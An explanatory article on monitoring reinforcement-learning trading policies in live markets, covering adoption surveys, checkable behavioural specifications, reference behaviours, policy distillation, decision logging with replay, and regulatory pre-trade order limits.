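# Monitoring learned trading agents in live markets: checking whether a deployed policy acts as its designers expect

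## Learned trading policies and why they are watched after launch

A learned trading policy is a computer program that decides when and how much to trade, using a rule learned from data rather than written by a programmer. Banks, trading firms and researchers have built such programs to execute large orders, quote prices, hedge risks and divide money among assets. Once a policy trades real money, the people who run it need to tell whether it still acts as its designers expect. They can't compare its behaviour with a written rule, as they could with hand-written software, because its rule exists only as a large set of fitted numbers.

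### One decision, taken apart

A trading desk might have two hours until the close to buy the last 6,000 shares of a 12,000-share order, while a forecasting model predicts that the price will dip in the next few minutes. The *state* is the trading program's input at that moment: the number of shares left to buy, the time left, the forecast and the recent volatility of the price. The *action* is the number of shares the program buys now, which may be zero. The *reward* is a number that scores what follows, such as the profit or loss. The *policy* is the rule that turns the state into the action.

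Hudson River Trading's *Intern Spotlight* (2026), a trading firm's blog post about an intern project, describes almost exactly this task. The interns solved it twice, first with a rule written by hand. If the forecast favours trading now, the rule trades at an even pace, which in the example is 50 shares a minute to trade 6,000 over 120 minutes. If the required pace has climbed above a threshold that rises with volatility, it trades everything that is left. Otherwise it waits. With a dip in the forecast and a threshold of, say, 80 shares a minute, the rule waits, and anyone who reads it can see why. A learned policy for this task takes in the same kind of information and returns a quantity, perhaps 35 shares, but no line of code explains why it chose that number.

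The interns trained their policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making*, a review of 167 articles, give the standard formal version. A policy π is a function from states to actions, and training searches for the π with the highest expected value of

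R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In finance the reward is often a weighted sum: return, minus a penalty for risk, minus trading costs, plus a term for compliance with rules. The weights are the designers' choice, and whatever they leave out of the sum has no influence on what the policy learns.

After launch, the reward may no longer affect the policy. A *frozen policy* keeps the same parameters while it trades, so its losses do not change them. A *retrained policy* is a new version that the firm has fitted to newer data to replace the old one. Some designs keep learning from live results as they trade. Even a frozen policy can start to behave differently, because it can meet states that were rare or absent in training. The state may also include more than the latest market snapshot. The best performer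 in the Hudson River Trading project kept a memory of earlier observations, so it could place different orders in response to identical snapshots.

### Predicting a price and choosing an action

Much of what people call AI trading contains no learned policy in this sense. The AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, illustrates the difference with two code snippets in *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* (2023). In the first, a model predicts whether a share's price will be higher in one second, and a line written by a programmer sends a buy order if it predicts a rise. The model may have a thousand inputs, but the programmer has fixed how the program responds to its prediction. In the second, the program reads the state of the market and takes whichever action the model rates highest. The programmer lists the possible actions but does not know in advance which one the model will rate highest.

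A good trading decision requires more than a good forecast. *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Trading Systems* (Felizardo, Costa and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which transaction costs alone sharply cut the profits of typical prediction systems. Today's trade also changes what the trader holds tomorrow and how much it costs to change that position. Reinforcement learning can account for these effects because it optimises the whole sequence of actions.

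What counts as an action depends on the job:

- In *order execution* somebody else has already decided what to buy or sell, and the policy decides how much of the order to send now. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) gives the action as a trade size or a participation rate, meaning a share of the market's current volume.
- In *market making* the policy posts offers to buy and to sell and earns the gap between them. One decision is where to place a quote and how large to make it. In the AFM's example a trained model sends a buy order to the fifth-best price level in the order book, the list of standing orders, because that action contributed most to profitable runs in similar conditions.
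- In *hedging* the policy already carries a risk, such as an option it has sold, and decides how much of an offsetting asset to hold until the next adjustment.
- In *portfolio allocation* the action is a list of weights, one per asset, that says how to split the money.

### What firms are known to use

For the 2023 study, the AFM surveyed and interviewed high-frequency trading firms about their practice in 2022. Between 80% and 100% of the firms' equity and futures algorithms contained a machine-learning component. Almost all of this was supervised learning, which fits a model to examples with known answers. The models predicted prices, largely from the state of the order book, and hard-coded rules then sent, amended or cancelled orders. None of the firms used reinforcement learning in practice, though most thought it might become promising. The AFM warned that its sample did not represent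 high-frequency trading in general. In June 2024, an economist at the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) still described reinforcement learning in securities markets as cutting edge in some applications and rare in practice (Bagattini, 2024).

Newer surveys show some growth in the use of reinforcement learning, though less than their headline numbers suggest. *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (AFM, 2026) reports a survey of 323 firms from the first half of 2025, in which 13 firms, or 29% of those using machine learning, said they used reinforcement learning. This count is not directly comparable with the zero found in 2022, because the newer survey covers a much broader population that includes fund managers and investment firms as well as proprietary traders (firms that trade with their own money). The AFM also does not say what the 13 firms use the technique for, and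 it could be research. Among proprietary traders with AI in use or planned, 65% used it to tune the parameters of trading algorithms and 62% to predict prices, which seem similar to the 2022 findings.

Counts across the European Union are lower still. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports 836 AI use cases from 728 responses to a survey in the third quarter of 2025. Only ten were in algorithmic trading, three in high-frequency trading and 19 in portfolio optimisation. These figures are probably too low, because only eight respondents were Dutch, and the AFM had found machine learning throughout the algorithms of the Dutch firms it sampled. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. The AFM noticed that a firm may say it doesn't use machine learning in trading, but answer "yes" when asked whether a learned model sets any of its trading parameters.

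Practitioners give a similar account. In *AI in Trading* (2026), the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, wrote that AI most often supplies inputs to larger trading systems, and that none of these systems is fully autonomous. In its case studies, reinforcement learning times orders, adjusts client prices and makes markets in corporate bonds, but the FMSB presents these as illustrations, not deployments. Its members also have a stake in its conclusion that existing controls are mostly sufficient.

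The clearest named case of live use comes from a vendor, Royal Bank of Canada, which runs a suite of execution algorithms called Aiden. The bank launched Aiden in 2020, according to a Verdict article with a promotional tone. *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, a report on the trade site Risk.net, describes Aiden as live for equities and built on deep reinforcement learning, with plans to extend it to currencies and interest rates. Both accounts appear to rely on what the bank says about its own product. Hudson River Trading tested its interns' policies in a simulator and does not claim live use.

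Agents built on language models are a separate matter and are developing faster. ESMA defines them as language models with access to outside tools, such as the ability to run code, use the internet or place trades. In February 2026 the FMSB understood generative AI to have no direct trading role in wholesale markets. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* counts at least ten brokers and platform vendors that connected AI agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026. This does not contradict the FMSB, because those accounts belong to brokers' customers rather than professional wholesale traders. The count is the publication's own, and a connection does not show how much the agents trade or how freely. In the Dutch survey, 78% of firms had no plan to introduce AI agents within twelve months. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI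 Agents Could Need New Rules* cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance figure that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI, but this covers finance as a whole and is weak evidence about trading.

So supervised prediction with hand-written actions was probably still the norm in 2025 and early 2026. At least one named bank uses learned policies to trade live, but none of these surveys includes a count of others.

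### Why tests before launch do not settle the matter

A firm can test a policy for months and still not know how it will behave in the market, partly because the market may change. Lillo (2026), in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, trained a market maker by reinforcement learning in a simulated order book. While buy and sell orders arrived in a stable pattern, it beat a standard quoting formula at every level of risk. Lillo then made the flow persistently one-sided, as can happen in real markets when a trader splits a very large order into pieces. The learned market maker coped better than the formula but still suffered large losses because its inventory filled up on one side. A test on stable flow alone would not have revealed this weakness.

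The policy also changes the market it trades in. A buyer who takes the cheapest shares on offer leaves only more expensive ones, and other traders may notice and raise their prices. In one FMSB scenario, a learning agent treats short-term price moves as trading signals without detecting that its own orders caused them. It then trades faster and pushes the price further. In another, two firms' agents with similar strategies pull back their quotes at the same moment, a problem neither firm could have found by testing its own agent alone.

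Simulators have trouble with both effects. The simplest kind replays historical data, so if the policy buys 5,000 shares, the recorded prices and the other traders' actions stay the same. A developer can add a formula for the price impact of each trade, but a formula does not reproduce a competitor who spots the buyer and adapts. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* criticises much of the research on learned execution for limited realism in its tests on past data. Finance Magnates' *UK Watchdog Puts Algo Trading Firms’ Risk Controls Under the Microscope* covers a review in which the British regulator found that most firms ran conformance tests, which check that an algorithm communicates properly with a trading venue, but that their simulation testing often lacked sophistication.

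Profit is a slow and noisy guide to whether a live policy is working as expected. Suppose a policy's expected yearly profit equals one standard deviation of its yearly profit, a respectable ratio for an investment strategy. If daily profits are independent and roughly normal, this healthy policy loses money in about 31% of quarters, while a policy whose expected profit has fallen to zero still makes money in about half of them. The healthy policy needs about 2.7 years to reach a 95% chance of being in profit. Faster strategies can be judged sooner. A market maker with thousands of small trades a day might reach a ratio of six, for which the same calculation gives about 19 trading days.

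A policy can also be profitable while behaving badly. One of the two training algorithms in the Hudson River Trading project, Soft Actor-Critic, tended to produce erratic policies in which a small change in the state caused a large change in the order. The interns attributed this to the policy fitting noise in the training data. Soft Actor-Critic still earned more than their hand-written rule.

### Three questions that profit runs together

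When a live policy does something odd, the people responsible for it may be asking whether the system is working as built, whether the policy is acting as intended, or whether the intention is still right for this market. The answers can differ, and each failure needs a different repair.

Suppose the desk from the earlier example has 6,000 shares left and 120 minutes to go when a software update starts sending the remaining time in seconds. The policy now receives 7,200 instead of 120, so the required pace appears to fall from 50 shares per unit of time to less than one, and the policy trades far too slowly. The system is not working as built, but the policy is still doing what its designers wanted, which is to trade slowly when that much time is left. Retraining it would waste effort and might make things worse by fitting the policy to the faulty input.

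The under-filling that Hudson River Trading reports is a failure of the second kind. Policies trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) were smoother and more profitable than both the hand-written rule and policies trained with Soft Actor-Critic. But the task was to reach a target position, and the PPO policies had a slight bias towards stopping short of it, which a desk that watched only profit would have missed. The post mentions no software fault. The policies did what training had rewarded, and the interns list further tuning of the reward as future work.

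Lillo's market maker illustrates the third. Its software worked and it quoted as trained, but its design wrongly assumed that buy and sell orders arrive in a stable pattern. Lillo restored profitability with a different policy, designed for a market without that stable pattern. The new policy's state includes two more signals, one that detects a change in the direction of the order flow and one that measures how unevenly the market maker's own quotes expose it to the two sides of the market.

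## Stating the expected behaviour in a form that can be checked

Designers must state a policy's intended behaviour in a form that live data could contradict before anyone can check whether the policy follows it. No record of trades could prove that a policy had failed to meet a sensible but vague aim such as "trade on short-term signals without paying too much in costs". A *behavioural specification* replaces such an aim with a list of checkable statements about how the policy should act.

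The examples from here on use an invented trading agent. It chooses once a minute whether to be long, flat or short in one stock, which makes 390 choices in a trading day of six and a half hours. Long means holding 1,000 shares, and flat means holding none. Short means having sold 1,000 borrowed shares, which gains money if the price falls. The agent's main input is a buy signal, a number that rises when buyers outweigh sellers in the order book. The state also includes recent volatility, the time of day and the agent's current position. Its designers expect the agent to keep its position in 70% of minutes, or 273 minutes a day, and to change it in the other 117.

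### Limits, ranges, directions and conditions

Nobody knows the right action for each of those 390 minutes. Software testers call a source of right answers an *oracle*, and according to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), tests of learned policies depend on having one. A safety property, or a rule about how two outputs should relate to each other, can also serve as an oracle without giving an answer for every input. Most lines of a specification likewise restrict the policy's actions without naming the correct one.

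The simplest way to state expected behaviour is as an absolute limit, such as never holding more than 1,000 shares. A computer can check every decision against the limit, and a single breach shows that the agent has not behaved as expected. But a policy can trade badly all day without breaching a limit.

An expected range describes behaviour over many decisions, such as turnover, holding time or the share of minutes without a trade. These measures overlap. If the invented agent changes its position in 30% of minutes, it holds each position for 3.3 minutes on average. Going from flat to long trades one unit of 1,000 shares and reversing from long to short trades two, so if one change in five is a reversal, the day's 117 changes come to about 140 units. Recording more than one measure is still useful, because a policy that changed its position every minute for the first 117 minutes and then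 stood still until the close would also have no trades in exactly 70% of minutes, but its holding times would be very different from those expected. Designers can base the width of each range on the day-to-day spread in their test records, and use statistical tests to judge whether a live departure is more than chance.

A directional relation specifies how the action should respond when one input changes. For the invented agent, a stronger buy signal should not reduce buying. Software testers call such rules *metamorphic relations*. For example, a program that adds two numbers must return the same result for (a, b) and (b, a), whatever that result is. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) adapts the idea to learned agents, using relations between states and actions that express what experts know about the task. To check the invented agent, a tester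 takes a recorded state and raises the buy signal by a fixed amount, keeping everything else the same, including the current position. The tester then runs a stored version of the policy on both states. If the policy chooses long in the original state and flat under the stronger signal, it has broken the relation. The tester can run one such test for each recorded state without waiting for new market events.

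*Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing learned policies, notes that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a policy that always stays flat passes a test that a stronger buy signal must not reduce buying. The altered state also has to be one that could occur. If the agent receives both the buy signal and the order sizes used to calculate it, raising only the signal makes the two inconsistent, and a strange response to that state is poor evidence of a fault.

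The last kind of line sets out conduct in named market conditions, such as a very wide gap between buying and selling prices or a stalled data feed. Such a line would have helped in *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for intraday photovoltaic trading* (2025). Abate, Zhang and colleagues trained policies to trade electricity for solar plants in four Nordic price zones and tested them over four half-years. In one Swedish zone in early 2024, the best bid temporarily rose above the best ask, which never happened in the simulation used for training. This was the only zone and half-year in which the median result was worse than not trading. A line that stopped trading whenever the bid exceeded the ask would have applied from the first such hour, long before the losses were clear. However, designers can write such lines only for conditions they think of.

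### The no-trade region

A range for inactivity needs particular care, because trading costs money and the best action is often to do nothing. Suppose being long instead of flat for the next period has an expected gain of g, and each unit traded costs c. An agent that is flat earns g − c if it buys and nothing if it doesn't, so it should buy only if g > c. An agent that is already long earns g if it stays long and loses c if it sells, so it should sell only if g < −c. When g is between −c and c, an interval called the *no-trade region*, both agents should keep the positions they have.

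If trading costs 1.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent) and the expected gain is one basis point, an agent with no position should stay flat and an agent that is already long should stay long. Both are acting correctly, even though they hold different positions in the same market. When agents trade over many periods, the boundaries of this no-trade region move because a position bought now may still be useful later, but the region remains. *On the Effect of Alpha Decay and Transaction Costs* (2025) derives the upper and lower boundaries for a trader who acts on a predictive signal.

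Option hedging also has a no-trade region. *Bridging Stochastic Control and Deep Hedging* (2026) credits Hodges and Neuberger (1989) with showing that it exists, and Whalley and Wilmott (1997) with a formula for its approximate width when trading costs are small. The width depends on those costs, the trader's risk aversion and the option's *gamma*, which measures how fast the ideal hedge changes as the share price moves. In the experiments of *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025), the best threshold for adjusting a hedge was zero when trading was free, and the no-trade region was wider when costs were higher.

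Inactivity can still be a fault. Abate and colleagues describe how policies trained with a common form of reward learned to do nothing when power prices were high. The reward included the cost of settling the plant's forecast errors, and a large part of that cost, which arose whether or not the policy traded, obscured the small effect of each trade. They fixed the problem by scoring the policy relative to not trading, so that doing nothing always earned zero. From outside, a policy with this defect looks much like a prudent one. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Inaction a Mistake?*, point out that a policy may be inactive because of costs, uninformative inputs or a poor decision rule. Return and turnover alone can't separate these causes, so they built an audit for flagged cases.

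The invented agent's 70% therefore needs both a lower and an upper limit. If the share falls well below 70%, the agent may be making trades that are not worth their cost. If it rises well above 70%, the agent may have stopped responding to its signal, or the market may just be quiet.

### What to compare the policy with

The 70% also has to be based on a *reference behaviour*, which is the recorded or computed behaviour that people compare live decisions with. The choice of reference determines which faults they can find.

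The most obvious source of expected values is the policy's own test record. A backtest runs the policy on historical data, and paper trading runs it on live prices without sending real orders. Either one gives a typical value and a normal range for anything the desk wants to measure. But the record also includes the policy's existing faults, so those faults will look normal. For the Hudson River Trading policies that stopped short of their target, a range fitted to the test records would have been centred on the shortfall, and a check against that range would never have flagged it.

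Live behaviour can also differ from the record when nothing is wrong with the policy. For example, every order may fill in paper trading, while some don't in the market. In *FR-LUX*, Zhang (2025) mainly attributes the failure of paper portfolios in live trading to transaction costs and shifts in market conditions. Zhang uses this claim to motivate a new training method, so it is more an informed opinion than a measurement, but it fits what simulators are known to leave out.

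A textbook rule does not depend on how the policy was trained. For executing a large order, the rule might be to split the order evenly over the available time. For hedging an option, it is usually the *delta hedge*, which holds enough shares to offset the effect of a small share-price move on the option's value. *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning and Deep Trajectory Based Stochastic Control Agents* (Fathi and Hientzsch, 2023) tests two learned hedging agents against this rule. The agents hedge a 30-day option, with share prices simulated using the Black–Scholes model, the standard model behind the delta hedge.

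When trading was free, the delta hedge was close to the best possible strategy, and both agents produced results close to it. Once trades cost money, departing from the delta hedge could save money, and both agents departed from it. On day 15, the changes in the reinforcement learning agent's holding had a standard deviation of 9.4, against 12.4 for the delta hedge. The agent left its position somewhat over- or under-hedged, while the delta hedge corrected every gap. The delta hedge was therefore a good reference only for the first experiment. In the second, a monitor that treated every departure from it as an error would have flagged behaviour that saved money.

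Fathi and Hientzsch also checked how results changed when they varied one condition at a time. As expected, hedging costs varied less as they raised the penalty on risk and more as they raised volatility. However, one of the two agents hedged noticeably worse as the option's life grew. These checks cover results over whole episodes, so they complement a directional test of single decisions.

A policy can pass a check against a textbook rule even if it fails to improve on that rule. For example, a firm may train an execution policy to use a price forecast. If the policy buys the same amount every minute regardless of the forecast, it will still match an even schedule perfectly.

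A third option is for the designer to write down a model of the market and compute the best action in each state. The computation also gives a value for each alternative, so a reviewer can see how much worse the policy's action is when it differs from the best one. The weakness is that these results depend on the market model. If the model assumes a stable pattern of orders, as the design of Lillo's first market maker did, the computed actions won't account for changes in that pattern either.

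A computed optimum may also rest on information that the policy never has. Abate and colleagues calculated what a trader with perfect foresight of prices and solar output could have earned. For a 10-megawatt plant, this was €98,700 a year more than without trading, while the learned policy earned €19,900 more. They link the gap to information that was unavailable at the time of each trade, so most of it is not a sign of a fault. A linear rule fitted to the optimum's actions performed well only when the market resembled its training period, and its yearly result had a standard deviation of more than €100,000 across test periods. In simulations by Zeng and colleagues, the policy and the optimum differed less once they limited the optimum to what the policy could observe.

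The fourth reference is a *distilled copy*, a simpler, readable model trained to imitate the policy. It helps people see what the policy does, but they can't use it to check whether the policy is right, because it also imitates the policy's faults.

A desk should probably write down its choice of reference before live trading starts. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how decisive a policy was by comparing its action probabilities with a reference set of probabilities. They tested the measure on simple control games, not on markets. The results depended heavily on the reference, they found no principled way to choose one, and they dropped the measure. Someone who picks the reference after seeing the live data could likewise choose one that makes an alert disappear.

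### How to distil a policy into a readable copy

Distillation usually goes through these steps:

1. Run the policy and record the states it meets and the actions it takes. If the policy computes a value for each possible action, record those values too.
2. Choose a form that people can read, such as a small decision tree, or a linear model that scores each action with a weighted sum of the inputs.
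3. Fit the copy so that it chooses the same actions as the policy in the recorded states.
4. Test the copy on states left out of the fit. Count how often it agrees with the policy, and let it trade in a simulator to see how much of the profit it retains.
5. Read the weights or branches, and compare them with the directional lines of the specification.

The third step requires a choice about which mistakes matter. Plain imitation treats every mismatch between the copy and the agent alike. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) argue in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* that this suits trading badly, because most of the time prices barely move and whether the agent buys makes little difference. Most of the profit comes at a few moments, so a simple copy that can't match the agent everywhere should at least match it at those moments.

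Their method uses the *advantage* of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and V(s) is the expected total reward from following the policy right away. In essence, the method looks for the copy that maximises the average, over the recorded states, of

Σₐ copy(a|s) · A(s, a) − η · Σₐ (copy(a|s) − policy(a|s))²

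where copy(a|s) and policy(a|s) are the probabilities that the copy and the policy give to action a. The first term lowers the score when the copy favours actions with a low advantage. The second lowers it for any difference in probabilities, and the number η sets how much that counts. The method works from a fixed set of records, whereas some earlier methods have to query the policy again in each new state that the copy reaches.

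Dispoto and colleagues tried this on a trading policy built from order-book data for one financial instrument. The state contained prices, volumes and information about time. At each step the agent could be long one unit, flat or short one unit. They trained it with fitted Q-iteration, which estimates the value of each action from past data, using boosted decision trees (many small trees added together). The reward was the position (+1, 0 or −1) multiplied by the next change in price, so if the agent was short and the price fell from €101 to €100, it earned €1.

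Dispoto and colleagues charged no transaction costs, which makes the problem much easier. Without costs, an action has no effect on later rewards, so the task is close to predicting the next price move. The no-trade region also disappears, and they left the flat action out of their charts as irrelevant.

The linear copy follows a very simple rule: it goes long if the total size of the best-priced buy orders exceeds that of the best-priced sell orders, and short if it is smaller. The paper charts the results of the policy and the copy over six training runs and calls the copy's performance satisfactory, but doesn't state what percentage of the profit the copy retained. It also reports no rate of agreement between the two for the trading experiment. A separate measure of input importance suggested that the original policy relied on most of its inputs, while the copy's rule needs only two. The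 other inputs may add little, or the copy may leave out much of what the policy does, and an agreement rate on new data would help to tell which. According to the paper, the rule is also profitable only "in absence of transaction costs", so it shouldn't serve as a template for a live agent.

Abate and colleagues instead built the readable part into the policy itself. Their policy adds a weighted sum of its inputs, which people can read, to the output of a small neural network, and training fits both together. The weighted sum accounts for 0.56 of the variance in the policy's output. As a rough guide, if the two parts were uncorrelated, normally distributed and centred on zero, the weighted sum and the full output would have opposite signs about 23% of the time. In those cases, somebody who read only the weights would expect the policy to buy when it sold, or the reverse.

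The five largest weights in the readable part barely changed between training runs and test periods. But people can misread even a single weight. In the zone that Abate and colleagues examined, the largest weight is positive and applies to upward revisions of the solar forecast. They interpret it as a push towards buying power. In their equations, however, a positive volume is a sale, and a producer that expects more power than it has promised would normally sell the surplus, so their interpretation is probably a slip. An expectation written in advance, such as "a higher solar forecast should not reduce sales", would have made the mismatch easy to spot.

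### When the policy and its copy disagree

Suppose the buy signal is strong and the copy goes long, but the invented agent stays flat. The copy may be too simple. For example, if it leaves out the current position, it can't reproduce a no-trade region and will signal trades that the policy is right to skip. The state may also be unlike anything in the records used for the fit, which makes the copy's output unreliable. Or someone may have deployed a retrained policy and forgotten to fit a new copy. If none of these applies, the policy may have learned something wrong, such as a response to noise in its training data that the simpler copy smoothed out.

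The disagreement doesn't show which of these is true. The models can also agree and both be wrong, because they receive the same inputs, and an error like the earlier mix-up of minutes and seconds can cause the same mistake in both.

The stakes of a disagreement help to decide which ones to look at first. Clifford and colleagues start from an established measure of how much a state matters, the gap between the values of the best and the worst action:

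I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

If the gap is tiny, it hardly matters which model was right. The measure is imperfect. In one of their games, it picked out runs that hit the time limit without finishing the task, and they got better results by also weighting each state by its closeness to the goal. Monitoring adds another problem. The values usually come from the policy's own training, so a policy that badly underestimates a danger will give a low score to the states that someone should check.

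The rate of agreement can also mislead. The invented agent keeps its position in 70% of minutes, so a copy that always answers "keep" would agree with it 70% of the time. A copy with 85% agreement could match all 273 minutes in which the agent keeps its position but only about half of the 117 in which it changes it. It makes more sense to measure agreement only over the minutes in which the agent changes its position.

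### A specification for the invented agent

Each line of the specification below has a number, a data source and an owner, who has to respond when the line fails. The agent and all the figures are invented. A unit is 1,000 shares.

| Statement | Number | Data source | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The position stays within its size limit | At most 1,000 shares long or short, at all times | Broker's position record | Head of market risk |
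| The agent ends the day flat | 0 shares at the close | Broker's position record | Trader |
| The agent usually keeps its position | 70% of minutes expected, 60–80% on any day | Log of the agent's decisions | Developer of the policy |
| Turnover stays in its normal range | 140 units a day expected, 90–190 on any day | Broker's trade record | Trader |
| A stronger buy signal does not reduce buying | At most 10 breaches in 1,000 recorded states, tested weekly | Stored policy, run on recorded states | Independent model validator |
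| The agent opens no position when trading is expensive | 0 openings while the bid–ask spread is above 5 times its 20-day median | Exchange price feed and decision log | Trader |
| The agent sends no orders on old prices | 0 orders when the latest price is over 5 seconds old | Time stamps in the price feed and order log | Head of trading technology |
| The distilled copy still describes the agent's trades | Same action in at least 75% of the minutes with a change of position, measured weekly | Decision log and copy, run on the same states | Developer of the policy |

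The owners matter because detecting a failed line is useless if everyone assumes someone else will deal with it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2018), which supervises British banks, expects firms to assign ownership of the controls that shut an algorithm down. It also expects them to review incidents, which include any case where an algorithm or a risk control does not operate as intended. A firm can hardly apply that definition to a learned policy unless it has written down what the policy is intended to do.

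Rules in the specification can conflict, so it also needs an order of priority. If the price feed stalls in the last minute of the day while the agent holds a position, the agent can't follow both a rule to send no orders during a stall and a rule to end the day flat. The desk might have the agent send no orders and let a trader close the position by hand.

Separate data sources make some faults easier to locate. Suppose the agent's orders stop filling. The agent is flat and chooses long, but the order doesn't fill, so it is still flat a minute later and chooses long again. The decision log records each choice as a change of position, so the share of minutes in which the agent keeps its position falls, perhaps to 50%. But the broker's record shows fewer units traded than usual. A more active policy would have raised turnover, so the trader should check the orders before anyone considers retraining.

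## Recording each decision and limiting each order

Before an order can reach the market, software turns market data into a state, the policy chooses an action, and a layer of fixed limits allows, changes or blocks the resulting order. A fault at any of these stages can produce the same strange trade, so a desk that stores only its trades can't tell which stage was at fault.

### What the log has to contain

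The log should let somebody reconstruct a decision months later. For the invented agent, a full entry might look like this:

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Raw inputs, with times | Order sizes on both sides of the book, stamped 10:41:59.80 by the exchange and 10:41:59.83 on arrival |
| State given to the policy | Buy signal 0.8, recent volatility 1.2%, time 10:42, position flat |
| Versions in use | Policy 14, input software 31, limit settings 9 |
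| Action probabilities | Long 0.70, flat 0.25, short 0.05 |
| Random seed and draw | Seed 2207, draw 0.31 |
| Action proposed | Long, so buy 1,000 shares |
| Order sent after limits | Buy 1,000 shares at €50.10 or less; no limit changed the order |
| Fills | 600 shares at €50.08, 400 at €50.10 |

The desk should store the inputs as the policy received them, because the data vendor may correct the prices before a reviewer downloads them again. Each input also needs two timestamps, one for the market event and one for its arrival, so that a reviewer can distinguish a correct price that arrived ten seconds late from a wrong price.

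The random draw matters because some policies choose among their actions by chance. In this entry, a draw below 0.70 means long, a draw from 0.70 to 0.95 means flat, and a higher one means short. With a draw of 0.81, the same policy in the same state would have stayed flat, and a reviewer without the draw could mistake the different action for a change in the policy. The seed, the number that starts the sequence of draws, is enough only if the reviewer can repeat every earlier draw in the same order, so storing the draw as well is safer.

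If a policy keeps a memory of earlier observations, as the best performer at Hudson River Trading did, the log must also include that memory. If it keeps learning while it trades, the desk needs a saved copy of its parameters after every update. In *Tail-Safe Hedging*, a proposed design for a learned option hedger, Zhang (2025) also recommends recording the software package versions, the hardware, the exact code version and a fingerprint of the configuration. Zhang would prevent edits to the records of changed trades and give internal auditors read-only access.

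Recording the inputs to each decision takes little storage for a slow agent. Fifty inputs of eight bytes each, recorded 390 times a day, come to 156 kilobytes. A market maker that makes a million decisions a day would need about 400 megabytes a day for the same inputs.

### Finding the fault by replay

With such a log, the desk can use *replay*, which means running the stored version of the policy again on the recorded states. Suppose the invented agent goes short at 11:15 although buyers far outweigh sellers in the order book. Its buy signal should have been about 0.8. Three findings are possible:

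- The log contains a buy signal of −0.8, while the exchange's own record of the order book gives 0.8. On the logged state, replay returns the same decision to go short. With the signal corrected to 0.8, the policy goes long. This is a data fault, and it fully explains the trade.
- The log contains the correct signal, but replay gives long where the log has short. The live program may have been running a different version of the policy from the one in the log, or other code may have swapped the action. This is a software fault.
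- The log contains the correct signal, and replay returns the same probabilities and the same decision to go short. This was a real choice by the policy. It may or may not have been a mistake.

The desk can test the later stages in the same way. It can run the proposed action through the stored limit settings and compare the result with the order sent, then compare that order with the broker's record.

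Replay needs an independent check on the inputs, because faulty software will repeat its own errors. In the earlier example, an update sent the policy the remaining time in seconds (7,200) instead of minutes (120). If the reviewer rebuilds the state with the updated software, the rebuilt state will also contain 7,200 and will appear to match the original. A separate calculation, such as subtracting the decision time from the closing time, would expose the error.

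An exact match is also too strict a test. The same model can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, and if two actions are almost tied, a difference in the sixth decimal place can change which one the policy chooses. A better test is whether the probabilities match within a small tolerance.

### Fixed rules between the policy and the market

The limits on orders are ordinary hand-written software, so a desk can read and test them even when it can't read the policy. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, separates checks made before an order leaves the firm from monitoring during and after trading. *Chapter II Resilience of trading systems*, in the version of RTS 6 that Britain retained, lists these checks:

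- A *price collar* blocks or cancels an order with a price outside set bounds, for instance more than 3% from the last trade. It covers both single orders and orders over a period of time.
- A *maximum order value* and a *maximum order volume* stop orders that are unusually large in money or in shares. The invented agent trades 2,000 shares when it reverses from long to short, so a volume cap of 1,000, copied from its position limit, would block legitimate orders.
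- A *message limit* stops a program from sending too many new orders, changes and cancellations.
- A *repeated execution throttle* counts how often a strategy has run. After a set number of repeats it disables the trading system until a designated member of staff turns it on again.

The throttle catches a failure that the size limits miss. Suppose the invented agent's orders fill, but the confirmations never reach it. Its state still shows a flat position, so it buys another 1,000 shares every minute. Each order is within the caps, but after ten minutes the agent holds 10,000 shares. An agent that is working correctly never needs more than two purchases in a row, one to go from short to flat and one to go from flat to long. A throttle that disabled the agent after two purchases would have stopped it at 2,000 shares.

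*Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires trading venues to apply similar collars and size caps, but a firm shouldn't rely on the venue's limits alone. The FIX Trading Community's *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet* defines separate codes for price, value and quantity checks in the standard message format for trading, and the log can use these codes.

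### Hard blocks and soft blocks

ESMA (2026) published a non-binding briefing on algorithmic trading in February that explains how strict these limits should be. As ESMA describes it, a *hard block* stops any order beyond a set limit, and no one on the trading desk can override it or evade it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Changing the limit requires a review that includes the risk and compliance departments. Where possible, ESMA wants firms to write hard blocks into the algorithm's code.

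A *soft block* has a lower threshold and warns the trader that an order is approaching a limit. The trader can override it. ESMA recommends that an override take some effort, such as retyping the order details, and that repeated soft blocks alert the staff who monitor trading in real time. Firms must have hard blocks, while soft blocks are strongly recommended. Both act on individual orders, unlike a kill function, which cancels all of an algorithm's open orders at once.

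Soft blocks are hard to apply to a policy that trades by itself, because no trader is there to confirm each order. The desk can hold a blocked order until a person responds, but the market may have moved by then. If the desk instead releases the order automatically after a few seconds, the block only delays the order and alerts staff. The desk has to choose between these options in advance, and the policy must not be able to approve its own orders.

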